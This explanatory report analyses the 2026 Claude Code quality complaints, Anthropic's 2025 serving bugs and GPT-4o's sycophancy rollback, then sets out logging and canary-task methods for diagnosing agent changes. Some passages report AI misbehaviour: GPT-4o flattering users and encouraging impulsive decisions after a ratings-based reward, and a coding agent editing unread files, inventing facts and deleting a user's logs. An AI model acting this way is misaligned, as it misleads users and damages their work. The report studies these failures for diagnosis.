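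### What the logs recorded

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Ben Vanik, 2026) analyzed 6,852 session files from Vanik's work with Claude Code between January 30 and April 1, 2026. The files contained 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects, three related to the IREE compiler. Stella Laurenzo filed the results as a public bug report in early April, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's blog post about the incident. Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, wrote the text of the analysis from Vanik's data.

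| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Edits to unread files are probably the most worrying of these. An agent may need few reads for a small fix, but editing a file it hasn't looked at is risky in almost any task. The count may be too high, because Vanik's description doesn't exclude files the agent had just written or files a subagent had read on its behalf. Both cases may have become more common, since full-file writes doubled as a share of all changes and subagents made 26 percent of the requests in March.

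The baseline covers only two weeks of one person's work. The 72 unread edits in this first period were 6.2 percent of the total, so the agent made only about 1,160 edits, or 83 a day. The same calculation gives about 625 a day in the second period and 930 in the third. The rise in unread edits from 6 to 34 percent is far too large to be chance if every edit counts as a separate observation, but the baseline edits may have come from just a few large tasks. Vanik couldn't extend the baseline backward because, he says, Claude had deleted his January logs.

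### Whether hiding the reasoning caused the decline

Claude models can write out their reasoning before they act. On March 5, Claude Code began hiding this text from Vanik's screen and his stored transcripts. It hid 24.7 percent of reasoning blocks on March 7, 58.4 percent on March 8 and all of them by March 12. According to Vanik's summary, this rollout coincided precisely with the drop in quality.

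Vanik's own estimates of how much the model reasoned don't fit that claim well. Each reasoning block carries a signature, a string of characters that remains in the transcript when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.97. Vanik used the signatures to estimate the median length of the reasoning in a block, which was about 2,200 characters up to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 once all of it was hidden. The big drop came weeks before the rollout, and the median rose slightly afterward. Vanik notes the early drop and argues that hiding the reasoning then kept users from seeing it.

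Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He wrote that it saved the time needed to produce on-screen summaries and did not affect how much the model reasoned. The signature lengths are consistent with this, although nobody outside Anthropic could check whether they still corresponded to the reasoning text once it was hidden.

The rollout also made a better test possible, because for several days some of Vanik's reasoning blocks were hidden and others were visible. If hiding them affected the agent's work, sessions with hidden reasoning should have had fewer reads per edit than same-day sessions with visible reasoning. Both groups would have had the same user and roughly the same mix of other changes. The published analysis doesn't make this comparison.

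Vanik also suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. The median signature length in the highest hour of the day was 2.6 times that in the lowest before March 8 and 8.8 times afterward, a figure that *Thinking Depth Regression* repeats. However, the highest hourly value after March 8 comes from 13 reasoning blocks and the next highest from 50, and without those two hours the ratio is again 2.6.

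### The three changes Anthropic identified

On April 23, Anthropic published its own account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company blamed three changes to the harness and said its API was not affected.

| Change | Start | End | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly cleared earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
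| System prompt instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The reasoning effort setting controls how long the model reasons, and longer reasoning is slower and costs more. Anthropic lowered the default because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users could change it back, but most kept the new default.

The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also temporarily cache recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper. Because the cached copy would be gone after an hour without activity, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning at that point and send a shorter conversation. The program should have cleared it once, but it did so on every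 later turn of the session, leaving the model with only its latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent could also lose its reasoning about the current step.

The result looked like a memory problem to users. The agent repeated itself and seemed to forget its decisions. But its stored notes had not changed, so comparing old and new copies would not have revealed the cause.

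Anthropic added a system prompt instruction on the day it released Opus 4.7 that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Users who upgraded that day therefore received both a new model and a new instruction, while those who stayed on Opus 4.6 received only the instruction.

An endpoint monitor would probably have missed all three faults, because it bypasses the harness.

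### Setting the dates side by side

The table combines Vanik's weekly ratios with the changes for which he, Cherny or Anthropic gave dates. The first and last rows cover only three days each.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | Logs begin January 30 |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | February 9: adaptive thinking becomes the default with Opus 4.6 |
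| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | February 26: Claude Code starts saving memories automatically |
| March 2 | 2.5 | March 4: medium effort; March 5: reasoning starts to disappear from view |
| March 9 | 2.2 | March 12: all reasoning hidden |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | March 26: reasoning-clearing bug |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end April 1 |

The ratio halved from 6.3 in the first full week to 3.2 in the last week before March 4, then halved again to 1.6 by the end of the logs. Medium effort may have contributed to the second halving, but it can't have caused the first. The reasoning-clearing bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, when the ratio was about the same as in mid-March. The instruction to write less came two weeks after the logs ended.

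InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that the symptoms in the logs closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but noted that Anthropic had not verified every claim. The dates rule out those causes for everything that happened in February. The symptoms do look alike, since an agent that reasons less may well read less before it edits.

The first row is a reason for caution about the measure itself, because the ratio fell from 21.8 to 6.3 before any of the known changes. Three days of unusual work, such as studying unfamiliar code before starting on it, could easily produce the higher figure. If the type of work can triple the ratio, it might also explain much of the later fall. Vanik doesn't sort the sessions by task, so we can't tell from his weekly figures how much of the fall it explains.

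The logs also stop too early to show whether the agent recovered. They end six days before April 7, when Anthropic restored high effort. A clear rise in reads per edit that week would have supported the effort explanation. Even longer logs might not have settled the question, because it is uncertain when the change reached users on Max, the subscription Vanik had. Claude Code's changelog entry for April 7 lists Team, Enterprise, API-key and cloud users but doesn't mention Max. According to Anthropic's April 23 account, all users had a default of high or above by then.

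Other users would also have had trouble finding a fault-free period for comparison. Between March 4 and April 20, at least one of the three faults was active every day except those between April 10 and April 16.

### What the user changed

Vanik was also changing how he worked during the same weeks. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March, encouraged by the results, he moved to five to ten or more, across ten projects. He acknowledges this in his discussion of costs, but his main comparisons of behavior don't adjust for it. A user with more sessions to watch may write shorter instructions and notice mistakes later. New projects also involve more newly written files, which the agent has less need to read.

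His most striking figure comes from a script that ran whenever the agent tried to stop. The script searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" or "known issue", and instructed the agent to keep working if it found one. It fired 173 times between March 8 and March 25, and never before March 8.

Vanik wrote the script in response to the behavior it counted, and added each phrase after a particular incident. A count of zero before March 8 is therefore weak evidence about February unless he ran the same list of phrases over the older transcripts, which he doesn't report doing. Some of the phrases also have legitimate uses, so an agent that truthfully reports an "existing bug" would trigger the script. The published category counts add up to 149, but the daily counts add up to 176. Installing the script also changed the harness, because it made the agent continue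 when it would otherwise have stopped.

The cost figures are even less reliable. Vanik counted 1,498 API requests in February and 119,341 in March, and estimated that the equivalent cost rose from $345 to $42,121. But he also counted 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally causes at least one request. The February request count is almost certainly incomplete, so the apparent 80-fold increase in requests doesn't measure how much work the agent wasted.

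These caveats don't rule out a real decline. Reads per edit, unread edits and self-corrections all moved in the direction Vanik describes, and he built the phrase detector because he was already having trouble. The logs show that the agent's recorded behavior in his projects changed substantially between early February and late March, but not how much it would have changed if the tasks had stayed the same.

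### The possible role of adaptive thinking

With adaptive thinking, the model varies how long it reasons on each turn, whereas earlier versions of Claude Code used a fixed budget. Vanik estimated that reasoning had fallen 67 percent by late February. Cherny replied that two changes would have affected it: adaptive thinking on February 9 and medium effort on March 3 (Anthropic's later account says March 4). Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a drop in February.

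Adaptive thinking is a plausible cause, but Cherny linked its introduction to the launch of Opus 4.6, so the model may have changed at about the same time. Vanik doesn't separate his sessions by model, so his baseline, which runs from January 30 to February 12, may mix an older model with the new one. If adaptive thinking had lowered the ratio at once, most of the drop should also have appeared in the week of February 9, but the ratio was 5.2 that week and fell to 2.8 the next. A late upgrade on Vanik's machine or a change in his work could explain the delay.

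Better evidence came from five transcripts that Cherny later examined, in which another user had reported invented facts. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default could not have been the cause. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made something up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while its answers were correct on turns with long reasoning. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to be allocating too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off for the time being.

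This is a comparison between turns, not an experiment, and the questions on which a model skips its reasoning may also be ones on which it tends to invent things anyway. The replies to Cherny's comment are inconclusive. One user wrote that turning off adaptive thinking made a huge difference, while another turned it off and still got poor results.

Anthropic's April 23 account doesn't mention adaptive thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests several possible reasons: the reasoning-clearing bug may have produced the same symptoms, the symptoms may have been a side effect of medium effort, or Anthropic may have investigated adaptive thinking as a cause and dropped the idea. The bug can't explain the February symptoms, because it didn't exist until March 26. It also doesn't fully fit the five transcripts, because it removed old reasoning from the conversation, while Cherny was describing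 turns on which the model produced no reasoning. Medium effort can't explain sessions that used high effort. The remaining possibilities are that Anthropic rejected the idea or considered adaptive thinking a design choice rather than a fault, but it hasn't said which.

Users could set both effort and adaptive thinking themselves, so that spring they could have tested the effects directly by running the same tasks with each setting on and off, in all four combinations. Without such a test, the evidence that adaptive thinking caused the February decline is circumstantial, although its timing fits better than that of a change in the model or in the work.

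A separate dispute about caching shows how easily evidence can be attributed to the wrong cause once a provider has published an explanation. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, a user named Sean Swanson analyzed 119,866 API calls and found that Claude Code had switched most of its cached text from a one-hour lifetime to a five-minute one between March 6 and March 8. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the change was deliberate. After Anthropic published its account in April, the blog post instead attributed Swanson's measurements to the reasoning-clearing bug. That bug shipped almost three weeks after the shift he measured, so it can't have started the cache problems, though it may have added to them in late March.

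### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's tests showed that lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. It announced the change in the release notes and in a dialog inside the program, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Averaging over test tasks may also have hidden larger losses on long, difficult work such as Vanik's.

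The reasoning-clearing bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, while a typical test starts a new session and runs without a break. Anthropic called this a corner case, but Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, commented that he had 11 such sessions open at the time and probably spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

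Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One was a server-side test of message queuing that affected only Anthropic's staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tried the public version could still see normal behavior. They took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether this display change was the one Vanik had blamed, but it affected which reasoning the model received, so investigators shouldn't rule out a change just because its purpose was cosmetic.

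Several weeks of testing showed no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. During the investigation, Anthropic used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop of that size is within the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured in coding agents, and Anthropic doesn't report how many runs it used. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the same drop, but using more evaluations also gave more opportunities for one to show a drop by chance.

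That evidence was enough for Anthropic to remove the instruction, since a short prompt is easy to restore, but it is too weak to establish how much the instruction hurt users. A Reddit user got better results after adding a script that countered the instruction, which InfoQ cites as confirmation, but the user had added several reminders at once and had no comparison without them.

The faults also reached users at different times and in different situations. In early March, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. When several partial faults overlap, one user may report forgetfulness, another hasty edits, and a third no problem at all, while the average across users may hardly change. In a hypothetical example, if a bug lowers success by 20 points in the 10 percent of sessions that have been idle for an hour, overall success falls by 2 points.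 Splitting the results by idle time would show the 20-point drop.

A version number does not always identify who received which change. Claude Code can fetch feature flags, settings that Anthropic switches on or off remotely, so two people with the same version may run different code paths. In November 2026, Anthropic added an option that stops the program from fetching flags and keeps each one at its built-in value.

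Anthropic's list may also be incomplete. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code was handing more work than users expected to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs. A user who checked only the main model's name would have missed it. Anthropic doesn't address these complaints in its account.

### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had investigated a similar wave of complaints and found the causes on its servers. InfoQ (2025) summarizes three bugs from Anthropic's report:

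- **Wrong servers.** A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context length. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of them.
- **Corrupted output.** A configuration mistake caused errors as some servers generated text. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- **Faulty token selection.** A compiler bug disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

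An endpoint monitor might have noticed these bugs, but its chance of detecting the routing error depended heavily on the share of requests affected. Anthropic dated the error to August 5, when it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A load balancing change on August 29 greatly increased that share. A monitor that sends 15 requests per check would have had an 11 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once in early August, and a 93 percent chance at the peak. Even if it reached one, a very short prompt might have produced the same answer as on a correct server.

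A user who first noticed trouble on August 30 would have looked for a change made that week. They might have blamed the load balancing change, which made the problem worse, and missed the error that had started it more than three weeks earlier.

Anthropic gave a different explanation in 2025 than in 2026 for why its evaluations had failed. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged step may not affect the final result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

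The diagnosis kept changing almost until it was finished. On September 12, Anthropic updated its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), to add Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the bugs. Ten minutes later, it announced there that it had identified the root causes. Anyone who had used Opus 3 as an unaffected control until then would have had to redo the comparison.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

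On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

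OpenAI found this fault in days, whereas Anthropic's lower effort setting stayed in place for five weeks. This is probably partly because OpenAI's update reached everyone at nearly the same time and produced one recognizable symptom. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

The order of the repairs matters when studying logs from that week, because Monday's replies could come from the new model with the revised prompt or from the restored model, depending on how far the rollback had progressed. Comparing Saturday's replies with Tuesday's would measure the combined effect of both repairs, unless OpenAI had also restored the old prompt by Tuesday.

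OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes in how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The separate tests could not have revealed such an interaction. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results for different combinations of the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the ratings reward alone would have caused the sycophancy.

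OpenAI said that users' stored memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Memories that record a user's grievances or convictions may give a flattering model more to agree with, while a list of favorite recipes would not. The average effect across all users could therefore be close to zero even if the effect on some of them was large. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have had to run the old and new models with and without the same users' memories, and it reports no such test.

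Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on a small, separate group of users, comparing ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. People often like flattery, and the ratings were also used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on this test. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the numbers looked good.

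OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. A user whose assistant became more agreeable that weekend could reasonably have attributed the change to a new memory or a recent correction.

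## What to log and how to design a study before the next change

Ben Vanik's published analysis doesn't sort the sessions by model, task type or settings, so several explanations for the change in his agent remain possible. Most of this information is easy to record while an agent runs, and some of it can't be recovered later.

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. By default, both programs already save the model's name, the user's messages, the agent's visible replies, and each tool call with its result and time. That is usually enough to count file reads. But their list of what these logs contain omits the harness's own instructions and the state of the agent's memory, and a change in either could explain a drop in the count.

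### A record for each run

The table lists what an operator can save for each run, and the rival explanation that each entry lets an analyst test.

| Entry | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | An alias moved to another snapshot |
| Provider and network address | A gateway sent the request to a different host |
| Backend fingerprint, if the provider returns one | The serving setup changed under the same model name |
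| Settings, with defaults written out | Someone changed a default, such as the reasoning effort |
| Harness version and feature flags | A release or a remote switch changed the harness |
| Hash and text of the full instructions | The developer or the user edited the instructions |
| Tool versions | A tool began to return different information |
| Hash and copy of the memory at the start | The agent, the user or a clean-up job edited the memory |
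| Memory items retrieved | The memory was the same, but the search found other items |
| Corrections, with time, wording and where the agent saved them | The user asked for the new behavior |
| Times when the harness compacted the conversation | The agent lost an instruction partway through |
| Task type and starting state | The work changed |
| Raw actions and replies | The scoring method changed |
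| Outcome, such as tests passed | The agent became less capable, and didn't just change its habits |

If a provider withholds a value, the log should say so, because a blank could also mean that the logging failed.

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Any edit to the text changes the hash, so an analyst can quickly check whether two runs had the same instructions. However, agents often insert the date and the names of temporary folders into their instructions, so a plain hash would change daily even without an edit. *Hidden in Plain Sight* replaced five such values with placeholders before comparing releases. An operator can do the same before hashing and keep one copy of the text for each distinct hash. The first request from a recent Claude Code release was about 74,000 characters long, so these copies take up little space.

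The hash should cover everything the harness sends, because the system prompt made up only 13 percent of that request, while tool definitions made up 77 percent. The study captured these requests by directing each agent to a local server, and an operator can check a new release the same way. A first request doesn't include instructions that the agent loads later, so the log also needs an entry each time it loads them.

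Corrections need their own log entry because a message's label doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, the coding agents from Google and Alibaba, add some text to messages labeled as the user's. A script that searched those messages for corrections would also search that added text. It could also misplace a real correction, since a message the user sends while the agent is working reaches the model with the next tool result.

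### Three sample records

In this invented example, an agent attempts the same task three times. The operator has configured it to use a model alias, which the provider points to a new snapshot on November 24. On November 25, between the second and third runs, the user tells the agent to explore less.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nov 23, 09:10 | Nov 25, 09:10 | Nov 25, 15:40 |
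| Model requested | coder-latest | coder-latest | coder-latest |
| Model returned | coder-1007 | coder-1124 | coder-1124 |
| Provider | Host 1 | Host 1 | Host 1 |
| Backend fingerprint | f3a | f81 | f81 |
| Reasoning effort | High | High | High |
| Harness version | 4.2.0 | 4.2.0 | 4.2.0 |
| Instruction hash | 9c1 | 9c1 | 9c1 |
| Tool versions (hash) | 77b | 77b | 77b |
| Memory hash | a40 | a40 | d15 |
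| Memory items retrieved | 12 | 12 | 12, 31 |
| Corrections since last run | None | None | 11:02, "explore less", saved as item 31 |
| Compactions | None | None | None |
| Task and repository version | Bug fix 7, e5d | Bug fix 7, e5d | Bug fix 7, e5d |
| Transcript | Saved | Saved | Saved |
| Files read before first edit | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Tests | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Comparing A with B tests the update, including any change in serving that came with it, and comparing B with C tests the correction. If the log contained only the requested model, the harness version and the task, the three setups would look identical and the drop from eight files to four would be unexplained.

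The list of retrieved items also shows whether the agent saw the saved correction. If run C had retrieved only item 12, the agent would not have seen it, and the analyst would have to look for another cause.

The operator would still need to repeat each setup to allow for noise, and to run the old snapshot with the new memory to test whether the model and memory changes interact.

### How often instructions change

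Claude Code had 494 releases between February 2025 and August 2026, or about six a week. Across the five agents in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, 29 percent of releases changed the instructions or tool definitions. If that share holds for Claude Code, its instructions or tool definitions changed almost twice a week, so a harness change will often fall close to a model update.

Most of the changes were small, but a few were very large. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool for finding the others, which cut the first request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. An operator who logged only the model's name would have had nothing in the logs to explain any odd behavior that day.

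Some changes directly affect what researchers measure. Claude Code's policy on code comments changed five times. Many releases instructed the model to add no comments unless asked, while later ones instructed it to match the surrounding code. A study that counted comments could easily mistake the effect of these policy changes for a difference between models.

Developers often don't explain why they changed an agent's instructions or tools. In the four open-source agents, the researchers traced these changes to 496 pull requests and separate commits (saved sets of edits), of which only 48 percent gave a reason for them. Another 42 percent explained only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature, and the rest gave no reason. An operator who wants to know what changed should therefore save the text of the instructions and tools rather than rely on release notes.

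*Hidden in Plain Sight* didn't test whether the changes affected behavior, but it cites a study of 35 Qwen Code releases in which tokens used per task rose by about 70 percent while the model stayed the same. That figure covers the whole harness, so the new instructions may account for only part of the increase.

Users and their colleagues edit instructions as well. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 files that developers keep in their repositories to tell coding agents how to work there. Between 59 and 67 percent of the files, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit. The median gap between edits was about one day for Claude Code and Codex files and three days for GitHub Copilot files. In a sample of 100 later edits, 92 changed the instructions themselves, most often by adding new ones.

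The edits tend to come in bursts, so a typical file doesn't change every day. If a model update happens during a burst, a comparison of the weeks before and after it would probably include several edits. These files are usually in version control, so their history is easy to recover. An agent's memory often has no such history unless the operator saves copies.

### Canary tasks

A canary task is a fixed task that the agent performs on a schedule. Good canary tasks resemble the agent's real work and include situations where earlier faults appeared, such as a session resumed after more than an hour. At least one should involve a stored correction. The operator starts every run from the same repository version and discards anything the agent writes to memory, so one run can't affect the next.

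Running each task with two copies of the memory, one saved when the study began and one matching the live agent's current memory, helps separate the effect of memory changes from other causes. If the agent averages eight reads with the old copy and five with the current one, on the same days and under otherwise identical conditions, the difference in memory explains the gap, apart from noise.

Suppose repeated runs of a task have a standard deviation of two file reads. To measure the difference between two periods to within one file, the operator needs this many runs in each:

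n = 2 × (1.96 × 2 / 1)² ≈ 31

The average request in the TraceLab data cost $1.01 at API prices, so 31 runs would cost roughly $31. That is affordable weekly, with an extra round after an announced update or an alarm from an endpoint monitor.

Over the years, canary tasks can become too easy or stop resembling the agent's work. An operator who adds new tasks should keep running the old ones for a while.

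### A frozen comparison agent

Canary results can fall even when the deployed agent hasn't changed, for example because a package server slowed down or someone edited the script that counts file reads. A second agent that stays the same can reveal such problems.

The operator downloads an open-weight model, runs it on their own hardware, and fixes the serving software, harness, tools and memory. They then run this agent on the same canary tasks, on the same days and with the same scoring as the deployed agent. Renting an endpoint for an open-weight model isn't good enough, because hosts change their endpoints too.

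The operator can use the frozen agent as a control series and subtract its change from the deployed agent's. But an outside problem may not affect both agents equally, since one model might retry when a tool breaks and another might give up. A change in the frozen agent is therefore most useful as a warning to inspect the tasks, tools and scoring before blaming the provider.

A frozen agent also can't show which part of the deployed agent changed. To find out, the operator can keep an old version of the harness and run it with the current hosted model. If the agent reads fewer files only with the updated harness, the harness update is the likely cause.

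### Overlapping runs before a model is retired

The operator should compare the old and new models while the provider still offers both, giving each an identical copy of the agent's memory and running the tasks in random order over several days.

It also helps to send a random share of real tasks to each model during the overlap and to give each model its own copy of the memory.

A series of overlaps can link models that were never available at the same time. If the second model reads one file fewer than the first, and the third reads two fewer than the second, the estimated total change is three. But the errors accumulate. With a margin of one file in each comparison and fresh runs every time, the margin after k replacements is

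margin = √k × 1 file

After four replacements, it is two files. Saved transcripts from the first model don't remove this problem, but they let the analyst measure something nobody thought to count at the time.

### Replay from saved states

A saved state lets an operator rerun a task after a problem appears. It should include the repository, the installed software, the memory and the conversation up to that point. The operator can then change one part and see whether the behavior changes.

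Replay can use either live tools or recorded tool results. Live tools let the agent finish the task in its own way, but they may return different results than they did the first time. Recorded results stay the same, but none is available when the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. This usually happens early, because repeated runs soon diverge.

Recorded results therefore work best for testing a single decision. For example, the operator can give the old and new models the same history of an agent that has already read four files, then sample the next action 100 times from each. If the old model opens another file 70 times and the new one 30 times, they clearly behave differently at that point. The test doesn't show how many files each would have read by the end.

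The histories also have a gap, because Claude Code and Codex encrypt the model's reasoning in their logs, as Zhu and colleagues note. Another company's model can't read that text, so it would have to continue without the reasoning behind the earlier steps.

No replay can fully restore the outside world. Websites change, software packages get new versions, and a customer who answered a question last month won't answer it again. An operator can save web pages and packages in advance, but should still mark which tasks depended on something live. The replay also needs to run in isolation, so that the agent doesn't send the same email or payment twice.

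### An analysis plan written in advance

A log with this many fields gives an analyst many ways to find an apparent cause. Writing down the main comparison beforehand limits that freedom. A plan for the agent that reads fewer files might contain the following:

- **Measure:** files read before the first edit, counting the main agent and its subagents together.
- **Comparison:** 31 canary runs on each snapshot, in random order and with the same copy of the memory.
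- **Smallest change that matters:** two files.
- **Noise check:** the same comparison between two batches of runs on the old snapshot.
- **Exclusions:** runs that crash before the first tool call, with the number reported for each snapshot.
- **Unannounced changes:** if the endpoint monitor raises an alarm, run the tasks within 24 hours and compare them with the last regular batch.

The last item lets an operator plan for a silent update without knowing its date. Analysts can still explore the rest of the data, but they should test anything they find there on new runs.

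Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) published a plan of this kind, *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, before obtaining results. They will reconstruct the instruction file as it stood at each commit, so they'll know which version an agent had when it wrote a piece of code. They will then group the code written between consecutive edits to the file and test whether different kinds of edit precede differences in code quality. The plan fixes the hypotheses, the statistical tests and the corrections for multiple comparisons.

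It also leaves out a rival explanation. The researchers plan to account for repository size, edit size, activity level and, where possible, programming language, but they don't list the model or harness version. If a developer rewrites the instructions because a new model has arrived, the researchers could mistake the model's effect for an effect of the rewrite. They do say that they will treat their findings as associations, not proof of cause.

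### Why the judge must stay the same

Replacing a judge model can shift an agent's scores, just as a second human reviewer shifted Zara's. Suppose the old judge gave the old outputs an average of 6.0, and a new judge gives the new outputs 6.8. The agent seems to have improved by 0.8. But when the new judge rescores the old outputs, it gives them 6.7:

6.8 − 6.0 = (6.8 − 6.7) + (6.7 − 6.0) = 0.1 + 0.7

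The agent accounts for 0.1 of the rise and the judge for 0.7. The operator can calculate this split only if they have kept the old outputs.

Each embedding model places texts in its own space, so the distance between a vector from the old model and one from the new model has no meaning. An operator who changes the embedding model has to embed all the old texts again with the new one.

It is safer to run an open-weight judge and embedding model on the operator's own hardware, with the judge's prompt and settings fixed. If the judge is hosted, the operator should rescore a fixed set of old outputs every month to check for silent changes. A frozen judge can still be wrong, for example by preferring longer answers, and newer agents may do work that it can't assess well. Human scores for a sample of outputs help reveal these problems. Simple events such as file reads and failed tests can be counted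 directly, which avoids the problems as long as the counting software also stays the same.

### What standards and the law require

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes voluntary common formats for software logs. An April 2026 version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* required only the type of operation and the provider in every record. It required the requested model and the agent's version when available, and only recommended the returned model and the temperature. System instructions and full messages were opt-in, so a developer who accepts the defaults may lack the evidence needed to explain a change.

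OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may not name the company that served the model, because many hosts use the same request format. Operators can add custom fields for copies of the agent's memory and for corrections.

The log format may also change, so the log should record which version it uses. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of August 21 they were still marked as in development and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

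The European Union's AI Act will require some logging, but only for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2, 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes recruitment, so an agent that interviews job applicants, as Zara does, would probably be high-risk if a company used it in the EU, but an ordinary coding agent probably would not.

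From those dates, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The Act gives a detailed minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't specifically require other systems to log a model snapshot, an instruction hash or a copy of the memory, so an agent could meet the rule and still be hard to study.

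Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether replacing an agent's model would count as a significant design change. A company that wants to rely on the exemption would benefit from keeping a dated record of its changes.

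Technical standards may eventually supply the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind, and CEN-CENELEC lists its publication date as May 2027.

### Privacy and how long to keep logs

Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise (Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Organizations that use such systems will have a similar six-month duty, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. Six months is often too short for a study of successive models, but keeping everything for years is risky because an agent's logs can contain passwords, private code and personal messages.

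Zhu and colleagues removed the text of messages and tool calls from their public TraceLab data. They kept the times, token counts and text lengths, and replaced users' names with stable pseudonyms. Other researchers can use the data to study cost and speed, but they can learn less about behavior. Claude Code has a separate tool for reading files, so researchers can still count its reads if the data includes tool names. Codex does much of its work through a general command tool, and without the command's text, researchers can't tell whether it read a file or deleted one.

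An operator can avoid part of this loss by calculating the important measures before deleting the text. It can then keep the counts, versions and hashes for years, and the full transcripts, encrypted, for a few months. The hashes need a secret key in their calculation, because a short note such as a name or a diagnosis is easy to guess, and without the key anyone could hash a guess to see whether it matches.

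If a user asks the operator to delete a memory, the operator must also delete the saved copies and can no longer restore that exact state. The log can still record that the memory was deleted and when. Canary tasks are the easiest records to keep for a long time, because an operator can build them from invented code and users, without private data.
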